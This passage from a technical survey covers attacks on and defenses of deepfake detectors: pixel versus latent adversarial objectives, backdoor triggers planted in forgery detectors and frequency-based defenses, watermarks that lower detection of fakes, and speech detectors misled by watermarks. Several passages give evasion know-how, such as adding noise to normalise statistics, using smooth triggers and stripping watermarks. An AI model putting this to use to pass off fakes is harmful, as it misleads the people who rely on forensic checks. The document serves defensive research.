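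Noise could be a particular problem for this defense, because adding independent normal noise moves kurtosis toward 3. If a fake's coefficients have a kurtosis of 22.4, noise with three times their standard deviation lowers it to about 3.2, close to the average for real images. The noise also raises the variance tenfold, and the improved detectors measure variance too, so they might still catch the fake, but only a test could confirm this.

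### Pixel and latent objectives against the same detectors

The word "latent" can also describe what an attack tries to disturb rather than where it makes the change. Demchenko and colleagues compared attacks with a pixel objective and a latent objective on AEROBLADE, HFI and RDD, three detectors that flag an image when a generator's autoencoder can rebuild it accurately. Both attacks work in pixel space, adding noise to a finished fake within a limit per pixel value, without changing the code from which the generator made it. The pixel objective increases the difference between the image and its reconstruction, while the latent objective moves the autoencoder's internal code for the image away from its original value.

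The pixel objective did more damage to all three detectors than the latent objective. One likely reason is that it targets almost the same quantity the detectors measure, whereas an autoencoder may still rebuild an image accurately from a very different code. Detection generally fell to chance or below at limits of three or four gray levels. The pixel objective's changes were also easier to see, with a perceptual distance from the original of about 0.38 at three gray levels, compared with 0.24 for the latent objective.

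HFI contains a low-pass filter. In tests with one of the autoencoders, its AUC leveled off at around 40% under the latent objective once the perturbation limit exceeded four gray levels, while AEROBLADE's AUC kept falling. Under the pixel objective, HFI's AUC kept falling too. The benefit of HFI's design therefore depended on the attacker's objective, even though the perturbation domain and limit were the same.

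Blurring or compressing the attacked images helped only slightly. Light compression disrupted some of the noise, but stronger processing also weakened the differences the detectors use to tell real images from generated ones.

The full version of RDD also measures how well a diffusion model can restore the image's code, and this second score worked better in one case. On unattacked Midjourney images it was close to chance, but it improved as the perturbation grew, because the noise moved the images away from the distribution the diffusion model had learned. The score weakened the latent attack considerably and the pixel attack much less. The test used only 100 images, and neither attack was designed to evade this score.

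### Why a filter leaves a backdoor in place

In *Poisoned Forgery Face*, Liang, Liang and colleagues (2024) showed that poisoned training data can plant a backdoor in face-forgery detectors. A filter can block a trigger outside its pass band, but the backdoor stays in the weights, so the trigger works again if someone runs the model without the filter. Blocking the trigger also helps only if the detector can still classify the filtered image correctly.

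Removing the backdoor itself requires changing the model. Liang and colleagues describe two common ways to do this. One is to train the model further on clean data so that it stops responding to the trigger. The other is to remove neurons that stay inactive on clean images, since these may serve only the backdoor. Both methods require access to the weights, which customers of commercial detectors usually lack.

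A defender can also use the frequency spectrum to detect triggers without removing them. Zeng, Park and colleagues found in *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers* (2021) that the triggers then in use left strong high-frequency artifacts. These artifacts arise because a small square patch has sharp edges, and blending two unrelated pictures makes neighboring pixels less alike. Triggers made by a GAN carry artifacts from its upsampling steps.

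Zeng and colleagues trained a classifier on the cosine transforms of clean images and of copies altered with random blocks, noise, shadows or faint overlays. The classifier saw none of the actual triggers in training but detected 98.50% of triggered images on average. A classifier that worked from pixels did much worse. It detected 1.38% of small photographs with a white-square trigger, compared with 90.50% for the frequency version. The reported accuracies imply that the frequency version also wrongly flagged about 12% of clean traffic-sign images.

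The same work showed that "smooth" triggers, which contain no high-frequency artifacts, can defeat the defense. Triggers made by passing ordinary patterns through a low-pass filter worked in only about 76% of cases and noticeably reduced the poisoned model's accuracy on clean images. A trigger that Zeng and colleagues optimized under a smoothness constraint worked in 97.25% of cases. The model poisoned with this trigger had 84.54% accuracy on clean images, close to the 85.50% of an unpoisoned model.

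Retraining the trigger detector helped only when the training examples were hard enough. After training on one simple filtered trigger, it recognized that trigger with 95.67% accuracy but missed other filtered triggers and the optimized one. When trained on the optimized trigger, it recognized that trigger with 82.49% accuracy and detected 89.37% of images with filtered triggers it had not seen. Similarly, searching for damaging changes during training protected SpInShield better in tests than using random changes.

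This method could also reject fakes that a forensic detector needs in its training data. Ordinary fakes often have high-frequency artifacts of their own, which the method could wrongly treat as evidence of tampering.

### Newer defenses that remove triggers

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes low-frequency backdoor triggers that are hard to notice in both the image and its spectrum. These triggers are particularly challenging for detection methods based on filtering.

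A defender can also test frequency bands one at a time instead of keeping the low frequencies and discarding the high ones. *Lite-BD* (Miah and Bi, 2026) does this with access only to the classifier's answers. It first shrinks a suspicious image and enlarges it again with a neural network. If the classifier's answer stays the same, it removes one frequency band at a time. A changed answer suggests that the removed band contained a trigger, and the method returns the filtered image. If the answer never changes, it treats the image as clean.

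The table shows how often triggers still worked on CIFAR-10. Without a defense, every trigger worked almost every time. ShrinkPad shrinks an image and pads its edges. ZIP applies simple operations such as blurring, then restores the image with a diffusion model.

| Trigger or measure | ShrinkPad (%) | ZIP (%) | Lite-BD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, a visible patch | 49.5 | 100.0 | 2.4 |
| LF, a frequency-domain trigger | 96.8 | 74.8 | 1.6 |
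| SIG, a wave pattern | 0.1 | 92.0 | 35.6 |
| Average over ten triggers | 39.0 | 40.4 | 7.2 |
| Accuracy on clean images | 69.6 | 87.9 | 88.2 |

Lite-BD took about six times as long on images with the LF trigger as on those with the BadNets patch, which suggests that removing the LF trigger depended largely on the search through frequency bands. The search did not reliably remove every trigger with its energy in a narrow band, though. SIG's wave, for example, still worked in 35.6% of cases, but this fell to 1.1% with a different enlarging network.

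Results were worse on other data. On traffic signs, triggers still worked in 20.0% of cases on average, and the BadNets patch worked in 54.4%. Accuracy on clean images fell from 93.3% to 82.6% on traffic signs and from 93.7% to 73.4% on small pictures of clothing.

Miah and Bi tested object classifiers, and their rule of checking whether the label changes could fail badly on a forensic detector. Suppose the detector correctly flags a fake that has no trigger. Shrinking the image may erase the forensic trace and change the label to "real", which the rule would treat as the removal of a trigger. If a trigger instead makes the detector label a fake "real", shrinking may remove both the trigger and the trace, so the label stays "real" and the rule treats the image as clean. In both cases the fake passes. The enlarging network could also add its own traces to a genuine photograph.

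A filter cannot remove some triggers without damaging the picture. *From Detection to Correction* (2025), a paper on face recognition, describes attackers who use makeup, hats or glasses. It notes that adding noise as a defense stops some attacks but often reduces accuracy too much for practical use.

### Watermarks that hide fakes from detectors

Wu and colleagues tested three watermarks. MBRS is built to survive processing, FaceSigns is built to break when someone manipulates the face, and SepMark has two decoders that tolerate different amounts of change. The table gives the percentages of real and of fake faces that three detectors classified correctly. The fakes include swapped, animated, edited and fully generated faces.

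| Change to the images | Xception (real / fake) | EfficientNet (real / fake) | CNNSpot (real / fake) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.19 / 20.82 | 99.11 / 52.73 | 99.96 / 27.87 |
| MBRS | 98.73 / 17.53 | 98.83 / 45.29 | 99.96 / 23.41 |
| FaceSigns | 98.62 / 10.91 | 98.83 / 38.60 | 99.82 / 23.09 |
| SepMark | 98.44 / 15.30 | 99.47 / 28.26 | 99.96 / 24.11 |
| JPEG compression | 84.49 / 32.15 | 1.13 / 99.89 | 99.89 / 18.06 |
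| Random noise | 99.93 / 0.00 | 25.07 / 82.61 | 100.00 / 0.32 |

The watermarks changed accuracy on real faces by about half a percentage point at most, but lowered accuracy on fakes in all nine comparisons. The largest drop was for EfficientNet with SepMark, from 52.73% to 28.26%. Wu and colleagues suggest that detectors classify anything without signs of forgery as real, which would explain why hiding those signs affected only the fakes. Compression and noise had less consistent effects, and both made EfficientNet classify most real faces as fake.

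All three detectors were already weak, so the results may not apply to a stronger one. The results do show that someone can weaken a detector by honestly labeling a fake as AI-generated.

### Training a watermark to help detection

AdvMark, the watermark that Wu and colleagues trained to help detectors, worked almost perfectly on the detectors used in its training. A version of MBRS that they tuned on Xception raised that detector's accuracy on fakes from 17.53% to 99.82%. The same marks lowered accuracy on fakes from 54.21% to 1.88% for FFD, a detector not used in training.

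Training on three detectors at once gave more consistent results. The published averages cover nine detectors, including those three. The other six caught an average of 44.0% of fakes without a watermark, 37.4% with ordinary MBRS and 62.9% with the AdvMark version of MBRS. With SepMark, the averages were 37.2% for the ordinary version and 69.5% for the AdvMark version. Average accuracy on real faces was also higher than without a watermark. Even so, CNNSpot caught fewer fakes with the AdvMark version of MBRS than with no watermark.

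The gain may depend on the encoder recognizing generators it saw in training. AdvMark's encoder receives the picture and the message but no label for whether the picture is real. To push fakes toward "fake" and photographs toward "real", it has to learn the difference itself, so it works partly as a detector. Wu and colleagues trained and tested it on fakes from the same four generators. With a new generator, the encoder might push a fake toward "real". An uploader who wants to deceive can also leave the watermark out.

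Tuning a watermark to help the detector can reduce image quality. When Wu and colleagues tuned MBRS on the three detectors, the average squared difference between the marked and unmarked pictures became about five times as large, but it hardly changed for SepMark.

### What a filter does to a watermark

A filter weakens any part of a watermark or forensic trace that lies outside its pass band. If a watermark hides a trace because the two overlap, as Wu and colleagues suspect, filtering out the watermark does not restore the trace.

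The damage that blur does to a watermark's message depends on the watermark's training. In tests by Wu and colleagues, Gaussian blur caused errors in 3.5% of the bits of an MBRS message and almost none in a SepMark message, because SepMark's training had included blur. One AdvMark version of MBRS, tuned on CNNSpot, had errors in 14.7% of its bits after blurring. Wu and colleagues measured only whether the message survived, not whether a blurred AdvMark image still helped the detector.

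Filtering is riskier when a damaged mark counts as evidence of forgery. *DeepForgeSeal* (Fernando, Fookes and Sridharan, 2025) describes a watermark meant to survive ordinary processing but break when someone swaps a face or changes an expression. The system labels an image fake if the share of wrong bits in the mark exceeds a threshold, so a filter that corrupts enough bits will cause it to label an authentic photograph fake. The system places the mark in features that describe the image's content, which should make it less sensitive to compression and resizing than a mark in individual pixels.

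A platform can avoid much of this conflict by reading the watermark from the original upload and filtering only the copy that goes to the detector. This protects the watermark's message but not the forensic trace in the filtered copy.

### Newer tests on speech

To measure what happens when a detector learns to rely on a watermark, Müller and Debus trained two copies of the speech detector AASIST on the same recordings, but for one copy they added the PerTh watermark to every fake. The table gives error rates at the point where misses and false alarms are equally frequent.

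| Test recordings with a watermark | Trained without watermarks (%) | Trained with marked fakes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes only | 10.7 | 0.7 |
| None | 13.8 | 31.2 |
| Real speech only | 16.4 | 74.6 |
| Both | 12.9 | 17.4 |

At a fixed threshold, the detector trained on marked fakes missed 80% of unmarked fakes, compared with 37% for the other copy. It also flagged 58% of marked real recordings as fake, compared with 0.3% for the other copy. Two other detector designs showed the same pattern.

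If a detector treats a watermark as evidence that audio is fake, a filter that removes the mark from a fake would help it evade detection. The same filter would also protect real recordings from being flagged as fake if someone had added the mark to them. Many processes besides filtering can damage audio watermarks. Müller and Debus cite a review of 22 watermarking schemes, none of which survived every distortion tested.

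A commercial detector showed a milder version of the problem. When Müller and Debus added the PerTh watermark to 100 real English recordings, the detector's false-alarm rate rose from 4% to 13%. The vendor confirmed that its training data had contained a lot of synthetic speech with this watermark. The WavMark watermark caused no false alarms. The detector caught nearly all fakes with or without PerTh, so it had evidently learned real traces of synthesis as well as the watermark.

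The remedy is to break the link between the watermark and the label. Müller and Debus retrained AASIST on the original recordings and a PerTh-watermarked copy of each, whether real or fake. On unmarked recordings, its error rate was 14.4%, close to the 13.8% of the detector trained without watermarks. Watermarking real speech now changed the false-alarm rate by less than one percentage point. On a dataset outside the training data, the error rate fell from 27.4% to 17.4%.

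This works better than a filter because the detector can ignore the mark without losing the frequencies that contain forensic traces. But a developer has to know which marks the training data contains, and Müller and Debus tested the remedy only with PerTh. For video, they cite RobustSora, a benchmark on the visible logos that commercial generators add. Training on clips with the logo removed and clips with a false one added recovered only part of the lost accuracy.
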